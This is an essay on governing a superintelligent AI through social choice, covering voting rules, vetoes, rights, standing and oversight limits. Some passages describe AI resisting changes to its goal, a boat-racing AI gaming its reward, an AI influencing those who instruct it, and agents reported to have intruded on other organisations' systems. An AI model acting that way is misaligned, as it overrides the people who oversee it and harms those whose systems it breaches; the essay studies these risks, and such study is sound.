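# Governing a superintelligent AI by social choice, and what this teaches about ordinary AI systems

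## What it means to govern an AI by social choice

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' views into one decision. It covers elections, juries and committees and, on a broad definition, markets, where people express their preferences through what they buy. The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet did early work on it in 1785, and the modern field largely goes back to a book the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Since the early 2000s, several writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that an AI should take its values from people in general instead of from its programmers. Designing such an AI is a problem of social choice, whether or not these writers use the term.

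A social choice problem consists of the people who have a say, their options, their views about those options, and an aggregation rule, which is a fixed method for turning those views into one result. Mahendra Prasad, a Berkeley researcher on voting and AI, gave a small example in a 2019 talk. Three friends are choosing between a pepperoni pizza and a cheese pizza. Two prefer pepperoni and one prefers cheese, so a majority vote picks pepperoni. But the friend who prefers cheese, say a vegetarian, won't eat pepperoni, while the other two would eat either. If the friends instead ask which pizzas each person would accept, and order the one that most people accept, cheese wins by three to two. The result changes even though nobody's tastes have, because the friends asked a different question and counted the answers differently.

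The hardest case for a procedure of this kind is a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The options are the goals or instructions on which the AI will act, the people may be everyone alive, and nobody can count on being able to undo a bad result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, traces the idea of superintelligence to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". In early 2026 Britain's House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence. Some prominent researchers have argued that it would be wrong to build one without the explicit consent of humanity, which raises the question of how humanity could give it.

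### Making an AI obey and deciding what it should obey

A vote on a superintelligence's goals is worth holding only if the AI then acts on the result. Work on social choice for AI mostly takes this for granted, which is a large assumption. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides the problem of aligning an AI with human values into a technical part, getting the system to follow a given set of values reliably, and a normative part, deciding which values those should be. No voting rule helps with a technical failure like the one Gabriel describes, in which an AI trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

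A complete technical solution to alignment would not settle whose goals an AI should serve, because even a perfectly obedient AI has to obey someone. In *Aligned with Whom*, Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct goals, which are those of whoever owns or operates the system, from social goals, which are those of society as a whole. For example, a social network's AI could do exactly what its owner wants by keeping people online as long as possible, while doing considerable harm to the rest of society.

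Gabriel doubts the "simple thesis" that engineers can finish the technical part first and load in whatever values people vote for later. Much of modern AI relies on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. That structure suits moral theories on which the right act is the one that maximises something, such as total happiness. It suits rights much less well, because a right rules out certain ways of treating a person however much good would come of them. If an electorate voted for rights, engineers might not be able to reliably build a system that respected them.

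The two parts are easy to confuse, and Andre Steingrüber and Kevin Baum complain that much of the literature does so (Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*). Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model towards outputs that people preferred in comparisons. Critics have attacked RLHF as a poor form of democracy. Steingrüber and Baum reply that it is only a tool for putting values into a machine, and that the people comparing outputs could as well be professors of ethics as members of the public. They are right about who can supply the comparisons, but their reply is less convincing when those people disagree, because the training has to resolve the disagreement somehow, and any method of resolving it is an aggregation rule.

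### Why ask the public at all

Developers could leave the normative question to moral philosophers, answer it themselves, or turn to society. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (not the Baum who writes with Steingrüber) collects three reasons for turning to society, which he calls the procedural, abstention and wise crowd justifications.

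The procedural justification is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Baum's slogan for it is "no taxation without representation", and he quotes Yudkowsky's remark that an AI's programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". Steingrüber and Baum try to explain this intuition. Reasonable people disagree about what is right, whether there is a right answer, and how anyone would find it. Proving that a set of principles was correct would justify building them into an AI that governs other people's lives. Nobody can do this, so the consent of those people is supposed to provide the justification instead.

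They think this argument is strongest as an argument about coercion, but even then it requires showing that an AI's built-in values can coerce its users, that the coercion would be illegitimate, that a democratic procedure would make it legitimate, and that a procedure run by experts could not. The claim of coercion is doubtful for a chatbot that the user can close. It looks easy to defend for a superintelligence running much of the economy, but the difficulty then is showing that a democratic procedure would make the coercion legitimate, since an outvoted minority would still live under rules it had rejected.

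A more practical argument, from a post by John (2025) advocating "Deep Democracy", is that if many people try to build a powerful AI around their own values, each has a reason to finish first, and the race destroys much of what they all wanted. A process that responds to every person's values gives them less reason to race.

The abstention justification is that some designers would rather leave ethics to society than do it themselves. A more respectable version rests on the fact that every moral theory so far faces serious objections. A designer might therefore reasonably decline to pick one and hope that a superintelligence, starting from what people value, will do better.

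The wise crowd justification is that many people together find better answers than one person does. It usually rests on Condorcet's jury theorem, which *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis* (Prasad, 2019) explains. Suppose that a statement is either true or false, and that each voter judges it independently, reports honestly and has the same chance, above one half, of being right. Then the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time with three voters and about 98% of the time with 101.

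By the same arithmetic, if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right about 2% of the time. That is bad news if large parts of humanity have "base or evil preferences", as the philosopher Nick Bostrom feared they might. Real voters also copy one another, which breaks the independence condition. Condorcet knew this and wanted the general population to vote by post, so that people would not meet and form factions.

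Steingrüber and Baum also object that the theorem could be used to justify consulting a panel of experts just as well as consulting the public. They add that it applies only where there is a fact for the voters to be right about, and a main reason for consulting the public was that nobody is sure there is one. Baum also finds the argument circular, because calling the crowd's answers "better" requires a standard. Taking that standard from the crowd proves nothing, and taking it from anywhere else means that the designers have already adopted an ethical view, which the procedural justification was meant to prevent.

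### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Baum argues that designers who accept one of these reasons and set out to follow society's views face three decisions. He uses a driverless car as a running example to show what each involves.

Standing means having one's views counted. A self-driving car can drive fast, which suits its occupants, or slowly, which saves energy and suits nearly everyone else. One study that Baum cites found that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how engineers programmed the car. If the car learns its driving style from its occupants, only they have standing.

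Measurement means finding out what each person's views are. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car trained on records of her driving will learn to go fast, while one trained on her answers to a questionnaire about how people ought to drive will learn to save energy. Both methods are technically simple and both arguably find her true view, so the engineer determines the car's behaviour by choosing between them.

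Aggregation combines those views into one. Baum's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it. Each message in effect counted as a vote, so a small group of persistent users taught it to be obscene. Microsoft had not planned Tay as an exercise in ethics, but Tay still had an aggregation rule. Giving each person one vote might have produced a better-behaved chatbot.

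A designer cannot avoid these decisions by leaving them to the AI. The AI can reconsider who has standing, but only by a method that someone has already set up. Baum compares this to women's suffrage in the United States and elsewhere, where women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

### How choosing a procedure imposes values

Baum's main objection is that there is "no one single aggregate ethical view of society" for an AI to discover. There are many, and the designers' choices about standing, measurement and aggregation determine which one the AI arrives at. Even when nobody disputes who is voting or what each voter thinks, different ways of aggregating the votes can produce different results. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters who rank three options.

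| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an option one point for each option below it on each ballot. C gets 25 points, B gets 24 and A gets 20, so C wins. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and passes its six ballots to those voters' next choices. A then beats B by 12 to 11. A third method, ranked pairs, starts from head-to-head contests. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majorities form a cycle. Ranked pairs breaks the cycle by ignoring the narrowest win, A's over B, so B wins.

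All three methods are well known, and each option wins under one of them. Theory doesn't establish which method is correct, since Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings, except letting one person dictate, meets a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. So a designer who chooses the rule may be choosing the outcome. Designers who use a democratic procedure to avoid imposing their values still impose some of them by choosing the procedure.

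Baum concludes that the abstention justification fails outright, because designers cannot build such a system without making ethical decisions. The procedural justification survives in a weaker form, since asking society can reduce how much the designers impose but cannot eliminate it. His criticism covers coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence do what people would predictably agree on if they knew more and had thought further, because someone must still decide whose volition to extrapolate and how. Baum suggests that designers might as well consider writing in an ethical view directly. An AI that gives future generations a vote could behave much like one built to maximise welfare, including that of future people. He thinks the decision to count future people matters more than the decision to use social choice.

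### Why a principled procedure may still be better

Gabriel cites Baum and agrees that social choice seems unable to settle the deeper questions of standing, measurement and aggregation, and that asking people to vote on how to vote threatens an endless regress. He still prefers a fair procedure to a doctrine that the designers have chosen. Even if a philosopher discovered the true moral theory, evidence and argument would not persuade all reasonable people, and building the theory into a powerful AI would force it on those who disagreed. When people vote for a set of principles, they actually endorse them, and Gabriel thinks this can give the principles a legitimacy that being correct does not. He does not expect to find a perfect method, but he does not think that is a reason to stop.

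Baum compares social choice with an ethical view that designers have deliberately selected, but a good deal of AI development fits neither description. When developers apply RLHF to judgements from many different people, they typically fit a single scoring model to all of them. Conitzer and colleagues, who do not address Baum's argument, describe this as "a rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". Developers at Anthropic said that they wrote an early list of principles for a model to follow "in a fairly ad-hoc way". *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) generalises the point by treating AI systems as social choice functions, which turn many people's input into one result. If that is right, developers already use a social choice procedure, whether or not they examine it. Conitzer and colleagues expect an examined procedure to be fairer, more accurate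 on questions of fact, and more widely accepted.

These replies do not refute Baum, because someone still has to choose the rule, and with ballots like the 23 above, that choice determines the outcome. But designers impose more when they write their own ethics into the machine than when they choose a voting rule and publish their reasons, so his objection gives little support to writing in the designers' ethics, the alternative he prefers to keep open. The objection is also weaker where people agree, since Baum himself notes that aggregation then stops mattering. Any sensible rule would probably give the same answer on whether an AI should avoid killing large numbers of people. The designers' choice of rule has the most influence on the questions that divide people most evenly.

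*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that any objective given to an AI favours some values over others, and so imposes an answer to disagreements that a democracy leaves open on purpose. A better rule would not remove this worry. If a single, permanent vote set a superintelligence's objective, the losers could not try again as they can after an ordinary election, however fair the count was. It is therefore important to settle what goes to the vote and how long the result binds.

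## Deciding what the vote covers and how it binds the AI

People could vote on a superintelligence's permanent goal, on a constitution that limits what it may do, on its instructions for the coming year, or on each important action in advance. What they vote on affects how much damage a bad decision does and whether anyone can repair it. No voting rule prevents all bad decisions, so that choice may matter more than the choice between, say, the Borda count and instant runoff.

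### What a mistake costs

In the simplest arrangement, one vote fixes the goal of an autonomous AI, which then pursues it without consulting anyone again. If the vote goes wrong, the mistake affects everything the AI does from then on. People may be unable to undo it, because the AI has a reason to stop them from changing its goal, since it would achieve less of the old goal if it were given a new one. Even a carefully worded goal can be a mistake, because the voters' values may be wrong. If the governments of Europe had held such a vote in 1750, the result might well have protected slavery forever. One advantage of the arrangement is that nobody who seizes power later can redirect the AI.

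If people can amend the AI's constitution, they can stop a mistake in it from doing further harm once they notice it, though they can't bring back anyone who has died. How easily they can amend it depends on how many votes an amendment needs. Take the 23 voters from the previous section, whose majorities form a cycle, the largest being the 15 who prefer C to A. Suppose that A, B and C are rival constitutions. If a simple majority can amend, some change always has majority support, and the AI's rules may never settle. If an amendment needs two thirds, which here means 16 votes, no change ever passes and whichever constitution came first stays. If that is A, the 15 voters who prefer C can't replace it. A high threshold therefore brings back some of the lock-in that amendment is meant to prevent. A constitution could instead lapse unless people renew it, but then somebody has to decide what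 the AI does after it lapses, and whoever likes that fallback has little reason to compromise.

An AI is corrigible if it accepts correction, new instructions and shutdown from those entitled to give them. People could vote every year, or every week, on what a corrigible AI should do next. They could then replace a bad instruction at the next vote, although some instructions, such as releasing an engineered organism, have effects that no later vote can reverse. In principle, this makes mistakes easier to correct than under a constitution that is hard to amend, but the system is also easier to abuse. Voters could instruct the AI to cancel all future votes, and a faction that took over the counting would control the AI completely. The AI might also influence the people who instruct it.

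A public veto over single actions lets people intervene earlier, before an action does any harm. If they approve a harmful action by mistake, the damage is limited to what that action does, though it may be permanent. People who mistakenly refuse a beneficial action lose the good it would have done, but they can usually approve it later unless the opportunity has passed.

### The price of a veto

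Suppose five bodies, perhaps an assembly from each of five regions, must all agree before the AI acts, and each independently approves a sound proposal with probability 0.8. The chance that all five approve is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so about two thirds of sound proposals fail even though each body approves most of them. For 80% to pass, each body would have to approve about 96%. If a plan has three steps that each need separate approval from all five bodies, a sound plan passes only about 3.5% of the time.

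In exchange, vetoes stop nearly everything harmful. The table supposes that each body approves a harmful proposal with probability 0.3.

| Approvals needed out of five | Sound proposals that pass | Harmful proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 74% | 3% |
| 3 | 94% | 16% |

Requiring four approvals out of five seems a good compromise for ordinary public works but a terrible one for an action that could kill everyone, because a harmful proposal is about thirteen times as likely to pass as under unanimity. The figures also hold only if the five assemblies judge independently. If they all read the same briefing, particularly one the AI wrote, they would tend to approve or refuse together, and five vetoes would offer little more protection than one.

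Vetoes favour whatever is already happening. If all five bodies had to agree before the AI stopped doing something, and each was 80% likely to want it stopped, the AI would carry on two times out of three. Stopping an AI should therefore be much easier than starting it.

No assembly could examine thousands of actions a day or meet in the middle of an emergency. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, suggests dividing the work between citizens and experts. An assembly of ordinary citizens would say what society values and how much risk it will accept, set limits on emergency action in advance, and judge afterwards whether institutions kept within those limits. Experts would diagnose technical incidents, because that work is urgent and specialised and may involve information that is dangerous to share. Xiyue has human officials in mind, but the same division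 could work for a superintelligence. People would approve classes of action in advance and keep a veto only for the few actions that are irreversible.

### Rights outside the vote

Under any of these arrangements, a majority could use the AI against a minority. Without such an AI, majorities face practical limits because police can't watch every bedroom, officials delay, and persecuted people hide or leave. American psychiatrists officially classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. A majority that believed them could have told an obedient superintelligence to find every gay person and "cure" them, and it might have succeeded.

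The usual remedy is a list of rights that no vote can override. But the economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that even very modest rights can conflict with unanimous agreement, not only with majority decisions. "Paretian" refers to the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should prefer it too.

The standard example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a sexually explicit novel. Prude's first choice is that nobody reads it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd's first choice is that Prude has to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is that nobody reads it.

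If each man has the right to choose between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, Prude's right ranks nobody reading above Prude reading, because he would rather nobody read it. Lewd's right ranks Lewd reading above nobody reading, because he would rather read it. Together, the two rights favor giving the book to Lewd. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, Prude because this keeps the book from Lewd and Lewd because the idea of Prude reading it delights him. The Pareto principle therefore ranks Prude reading above Lewd reading, which makes the overall ranking circular.

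An AI in charge of the book would have no good option. If it gave the book to Lewd, it would reject an outcome both men prefer. If it gave the book to Prude, it would override his right not to read it, and if it destroyed the book, it would override Lewd's right to read it. Sen proved that no rule can work for every possible set of preferences, follow unanimous preferences, and give at least two people the final say over one private matter each. An AI that acted only where people agreed, as CEV roughly would, could still face this conflict, because following a unanimous preference can mean overriding someone's rights.

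Designers who want to keep rights outside the vote must therefore accept that the AI will sometimes refuse something everybody wants. One way to avoid this is to have the AI ignore people's preferences about other people's private lives. Lewd then gets the book and the conflict disappears. But somebody has to decide what counts as private. Most people would call it meddling to care what a neighbour reads, but few would say the same about caring whether he breeds viruses in his garage.

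Another possibility is to let people trade their rights. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promised to leave it alone, and both would be happier. In ordinary life this bargain would probably collapse, since nobody can check that Prude is reading. A superintelligence could check, but making rights easier to trade would also make it easier to pressure people into giving them up.

Perhaps the most natural solution for a constitution is to use agreement only to choose the list of rights. The AI would protect the choices on the list, even against a later unanimous wish, until people amended the list. Voters can repeal an easily amended right just when a minority needs it, but if nobody can ever amend a right, its authors' errors become as permanent as errors in a permanent goal. A short list that is hard but not impossible to change seems the least bad compromise.

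### Spreading AI among people instead of voting on it

Some people who fear majorities would rather not vote on the conduct of an artificial superintelligence (ASI) at all. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, points out that people use "democratising AI" to mean either giving many people access to powerful AI or putting a democratic government, or the voters directly, in charge of a single dominant AI. Dickens objects to the second because it forces everyone to do what the majority wants, whereas many people with their own AIs could each protect their own interests.

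Whoever builds the first superintelligence may decide not to share it. Dickens sketches a gradual way around this. Developers first give everyone a personal assistant that is clever but not superintelligent. They then make an improvement small enough that the new AI could not defeat all the old ones combined, give everyone the new version, and repeat. A developer who kept the latest version would start a fight with the rest of the world and lose. Dickens gives this plan perhaps a 1–10% chance of solving the sharing problem, and doubts it would help stop one person with a personal superintelligence from doing catastrophic damage if attacking is easier than defending. Many AIs with different goals might also go to war or threaten one another with torture.

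The plan protects minorities less well than it first appears. It assumes that many AIs together can defeat a stronger one. If so, the combined AIs of 90% of the population can presumably defeat those of the other 10%. A minority would still need either the majority to respect its rights or an advantage in defence so large that oppressing it would take great resources.

Spreading AI also doesn't avoid the need for collective decisions. Dickens concedes that keeping progress slow enough would take a binding international agreement, with monitoring of computer chips and a way to shut down any country or company that broke it. He would prefer to use such an agreement to pause development entirely. He also wishes people could vote on whether companies may build a dangerous superintelligence, so he objects to majorities running people's lives, not to every public vote about AI.

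### When the AI is far more capable than its voters

Even if voters choose a good constitution, they may be unable to tell whether the AI is following it. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government take for granted that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. He examines a superintelligence with limited authority over a specified field, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Humans keep all other powers, can override the AI or end its role, and must regularly reauthorise it. Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job, and tests the arrangement on six dimensions.

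| Dimension | What it requires | Result for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Fails, because the reasoning may be beyond them |
| Accountability | Overseers can inspect, question and punish | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the AI or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Nobody has unchecked power to interfere in others' lives | Fails, because the gap in ability itself gives that power |
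| Subsidiarity | The AI decides only what lower levels cannot | Fails, because its success invites wider powers |
| Institutional resilience | Society can cope if the institution fails | Fails, because everything hangs on one AI |

Rost calls the four failures structural, meaning they would persist however engineers built the AI. He thinks better institutions might fix two of them. Independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the AI's mandate, which would help with subsidiarity. Several AIs that checked one another would remove the single point of failure.

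Legitimacy and non-domination are harder to repair in this way. Rost's standard of legitimacy comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that citizens must be able to assess the reasons behind political power. If the AI's reasoning is merely opaque, researchers may learn to read it, and Rost grants that the problem is then one for engineers. If the reasoning involves steps that no human mind can follow, full access won't help, and forcing the AI to reason only in ways that people understand would take away much of its advantage. The failure of legitimacy is the more debatable of the two, since nobody knows whether superintelligent reasoning would be incomprehensible or just very long.

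Non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom people are unfree whenever someone *could* interfere with them arbitrarily, even if he never does, as with a slave who has a kind master. People dominated by an ordinary institution can reform its oversight or replace its officials, but when the power comes from a permanent gap in ability, there is no official to replace, and existing theory doesn't explain what effective control would mean. Non-domination is also difficult to combine with voting among equals. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, argues that Pettit's idea of freedom is open to a version of Sen's paradox.

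Rost's most useful observation may be that the safeguards on a superintelligence fail together. A central bank can be secretive, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint someone else, so each check makes up for weaknesses in the others. The checks on a superintelligence all depend on whether humans can judge its performance. If they can't, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination weaken at once.

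### An AI that only carries out votes

Rost's AI makes its own decisions within its mandate. Some of this analysis would not apply to an AI that only carried out the results of human votes, but more of it would apply than one might expect.

Legitimacy improves most, because if people vote to spend more on fighting malaria than on space travel, the reasons are their own and they can understand them. But an instruction rarely specifies how to carry it out. An AI told to end malaria within ten years might have to choose between new drugs, draining wetlands and releasing genetically altered mosquitoes, and no one may be able to understand its reasons. The vaguer the instruction, the more the AI governs and the harder it is to hold accountable. Anyone can see whether people still get malaria, but checking whether an AI has made society "fairer" takes the kind of judgement that Rost expects overseers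 to lack.

Subsidiarity and resilience hardly improve. Voters who like the results can hand the AI one field after another, each by a proper vote, which is one of the routes to expansion that Rost describes. A society that relies on one AI to carry out all its decisions also has a single point of failure, whoever makes the decisions.

Binding an AI to votes removes its power to dominate people only if engineers can guarantee that it obeys. An AI that obeys every vote but could stop obeying still has the power Pettit objects to. If engineers somehow made disobedience impossible, the AI would no longer dominate anyone, but the majority instructing it could dominate everybody else. Rights against the majority therefore become more important as the AI becomes more obedient.

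Nobody can currently guarantee that a superintelligence would obey. Rost sees three obvious reasons it might accept constraints: it wants to, its construction makes escape impossible, or it isn't capable enough to escape. The first restates the alignment problem, nobody has demonstrated the second for an AI of this kind, and the third contradicts the assumption that it is a superintelligence. He leaves open a fourth, that a capable AI might conclude that it should accept human control because trust is useful to it, but voters would then depend on the AI's continued agreement.

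AI systems much weaker than a superintelligence already go beyond what their operators can properly authorise. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, reports that AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' systems over the previous several months. OpenAI's case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI published a report on the breach in August 2026. A plan for governing by vote needs an AI that stays within its instructions every time it matters, and the leading developers have not yet built one. The Hugging Face breach is only weak evidence of how often agents overstep or how a superintelligence would behave.

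### Voting on the pace of development

A vote might still bind the people who build an AI, even if it can't reliably bind the AI itself. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. It doesn't specify how the public should take part. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a global citizens' assembly on pacing that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

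Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Tang base their case on the view that the race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people treat it. If it were a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be each side's best strategy whatever the others did. The stag hunt is named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter settles for the hare only when he stops trusting the others.

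A small loss of trust can lead a company to race instead of slowing down, as an invented example shows. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each company, racing is worth 6 whatever the others do, and slowing down while a rival races is worth nothing. A company then does better to slow down only if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that all its rivals will too. If it has four rivals and gives each an independent 90% chance of slowing down, the chance that all four will is about 66%, so it slows down. If it gives each only an 85% chance, the combined chance falls to about 52%, so it races.

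On this view, the companies and governments need assurance more than they need a world government to force them. Landemore and Tang say that assurance requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Outside evaluators with access to the companies' systems could do some of the verification, but a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators whom the companies bring in and who use the companies' own definitions of risk. An assembly independent of all companies and governments could be a more believable witness.

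The weak point is the assumption that everyone prefers the stag, which here means a shared slowdown. Hendrix reports that President Trump, rejecting a slowdown in September 2026, said that "whoever wins AI, wins". A government that really values winning above a shared slowdown is in something closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Assurance that others will slow down won't change its mind, but public pressure might. In five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though the wording differed between polls and none covered other countries.

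The pace of AI development is a good subject for a vote because a decision to go too slowly is easier to reverse than a decision to go too fast. If an assembly slows development too much, people wait longer for new medicines, and some will die who could have been saved. That is a serious harm, but the assembly can change its mind the next year. If it allows a superintelligence too early, it may not get a chance to reconsider.

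A month before the essay on pace, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* set out a broader plan for a global constitution for AI. AI chatbots would first consult very large numbers of people and produce a draft within months. Participants would then debate it online, with AI facilitators. If time allowed, local and national assemblies, ideally with referendums, would feed into a concluding global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts. This is a sensible plan when we don't know how much time is left, because there is always a draft to use that can still be changed later.

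The result would bind governments and companies only as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court could enforce it, but those who ignored it would damage their reputations and might lose access to joint research and computer chips. Landemore admits that many signatories of the Declaration violate it daily. Such a norm also takes decades to gain force, which may be too slow for AI.

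She accepts that the first consultation would miss a good part of humanity, but replies that most early democratic constitutions left out women and later generations corrected this without discarding the constitutions. Those generations could do so because the constitutions remained open to change and nobody could enforce them perfectly. If a superintelligence had permanently enforced the first version, the people that version left out could never have been included.

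## Deciding whose views count

Before anyone can vote on what an AI should do, somebody has to decide who has standing. In Baum's example of a driverless car, the occupants gain from speed while people outside bear most of the pollution, so the result can depend heavily on who votes. Suppose a rich country has 1,000 adults, of whom 600 ride in driverless cars, and its poorer neighbour has 2,000, of whom 200 do. All the riders want the cars to go fast, and everyone else wants them to go slowly. If only riders vote, speed wins by 800 to 0. If the rich country votes alone, speed wins by 600 to 400. If both countries vote, speed loses by 2,200 to 800.

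### Why an electorate cannot choose itself

Somebody has to choose the first electorate by some means other than a vote, because each electorate, if asked who should vote, would approve of itself. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. If everyone votes to protect the result he or she wants, a vote among the rich country's adults on whether to admit their neighbours goes against the neighbours by 600 to 400. When the adults of both countries vote, the neighbours get in by 2,200 to 800.

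F. G. Whelan concluded that democratic theory cannot settle who belongs to the group making a decision, because any method of group decision-making presupposes the group. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, replies that democracy is an ideal as well as a method, and that the ideal contains an answer. According to the "all affected principle", people should have influence over the decisions that affect them in relevant ways. He imagines the American government holding a referendum on where to test a nuclear weapon. Fallout from a test in the Nevada desert would harm only Americans, while the wind would carry fallout from a test near the Mexican border into Mexico. If Americans vote for the border, the referendum violates the principle even if the votes are counted correctly, because the affected Mexicans could not vote.

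Whelan objected that the principle requires a different electorate for every decision. Arrhenius accepts that this makes the principle useless as an everyday method, but thinks it can still be a standard for judging the methods people use. The objection is also weaker for a vote on a superintelligence's goals, because practically everyone would be affected.

The principle still leaves much open. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a person's choice of whom to marry deeply affects the suitors she turns down. She should be considerate of their feelings, but they shouldn't get a vote, so people can have a claim to consideration without a claim to a say. The right electorate may also depend on what the AI does. Miller argues in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that who votes, what they vote on and where the result applies should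 be considered together. A city's residents could reasonably be the only voters for an AI that just ran the city's buses, but not for a superintelligence with worldwide powers.

### Designers, users and citizens

Designers understand the AI better than anyone else and could probably agree on its goals quickly. But they are few and, as Baum points out, disproportionately men from certain backgrounds. Car designers also depend on sales, so they would probably favour speed, and the people who breathe the pollution could not vote them out.

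Users know what they want from a product and often pay for it, and a car can easily learn from the people inside it. Developers of ordinary AI products have similar reasons to listen to users first. But in the example, all 800 riders are content while 2,200 other people bear burdens they never agreed to. With a superintelligence, the word "user" loses most of its meaning, because people who never gave it an instruction would still live with the results.

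The citizens of one state are a practical electorate because the state already has an electoral roll, courts to settle disputes and some power over the companies building the AI. But when the rich country votes for speed, some of its pollution crosses the border, much like the fallout in Arrhenius's example. If the vote were about a superintelligence, other governments would have a strong reason to build a rival or sabotage the first one.

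Giving every living adult a vote meets that objection, and the cars slow down. However, there is no worldwide electoral roll, and some governments would tell their citizens how to vote. Powerful countries would also have to give up control. Americans make up less than 5% of the world's adults, so an American government that could have built a superintelligence for its own voters would give away nearly all of those voters' control over it.

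### Children and people with cruel aims

Countries exclude children from elections because children lack the knowledge and judgement to vote well. But about a quarter of humanity is under 15, and they will live with the result longest. Baum thinks that excluding them may not matter much if their parents have standing, since parents generally care about their children's future. In the rich country, 300 child voters would slow the cars only if at least 251 of them wanted that. Including children could matter more on questions that divide the generations, such as the treatment of gay people, whom the young tend to accept more readily.

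Parents could vote on their children's behalf. A couple with five children would then have seven votes, and nothing would stop them from using all seven for their own views. A simpler solution is to let children join the electorate as they grow up, but this works only if votes recur. If a single vote sets the AI's goal permanently, anyone who is a child at the time will never have a say.

Excluding people with cruel aims has more appeal. Baum imagines them training driverless cars to drive dangerously, and notes that some democracies already take the vote away from convicted criminals. But somebody has to decide who is too antisocial to vote, and ideas about this change. Psychiatrists once classified homosexuality as a disorder, and might have excluded gay people on those grounds. Excluding a small group also achieves little under majority rule, since the other 99% of voters would outvote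 1% anyway, although under some bargaining rules a group that small can win large concessions.

It would be much worse if most people had cruel aims. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia-style page on CEV, considers a world in which 90% of people would, even after long reflection, happily own artificial people as slaves. It proposes that the AI first work out what everyone would agree on, and then whether the people who contributed to the project would, after similar reflection, find the result tolerable. They can only accept or reject it. If they would reject it, the AI repeats the first step, leaving out any part of people's reasoning that, given unchecked power, would ignore everybody else's wishes and welfare. If the contributors would reject that result too, the AI shuts down.

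The page describes this as a kind of poetic justice, because someone willing to override everybody else can hardly complain when others override him. But the contributors get a veto that nobody else has, and the filter depends on who counts as "everybody else". If animals count, much of humanity might fail the test, and if they don't, the designers have already decided an important question about animals. It seems better to limit what anyone can vote for. A rule against slavery protects artificial people no matter how many voters want to own them, and nobody has to judge which voters are decent enough to take part.

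### Proxies for future people and animals

People without a vote can still matter to those who have one. Someone has direct standing if the procedure counts her own views, and indirect standing if she affects the outcome only to the extent that voters care about her.

Indirect standing serves future people poorly if voters are impatient, and Baum notes that people generally value future events less than present ones. The Earth may stay habitable for a few billion years, so future people could vastly outnumber the living. An AI that counted only the present generation's views might help that generation use up resources and leave pollution to later generations.

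Nobody can survey the unborn, so giving them direct standing requires a proxy. If the proxy cast one vote for each of 100 billion future people, it would outvote all eight billion people alive, and whoever appointed it would control the AI. Giving the proxy a fixed share of the votes is safer. If it gets 250 votes in the rich country, a fifth of the new total, and uses them to oppose pollution, slow driving wins by 650 to 600. With a 15% share for the proxy, slow driving would have lost. The designers have to choose the share, so in this example they determine the result.

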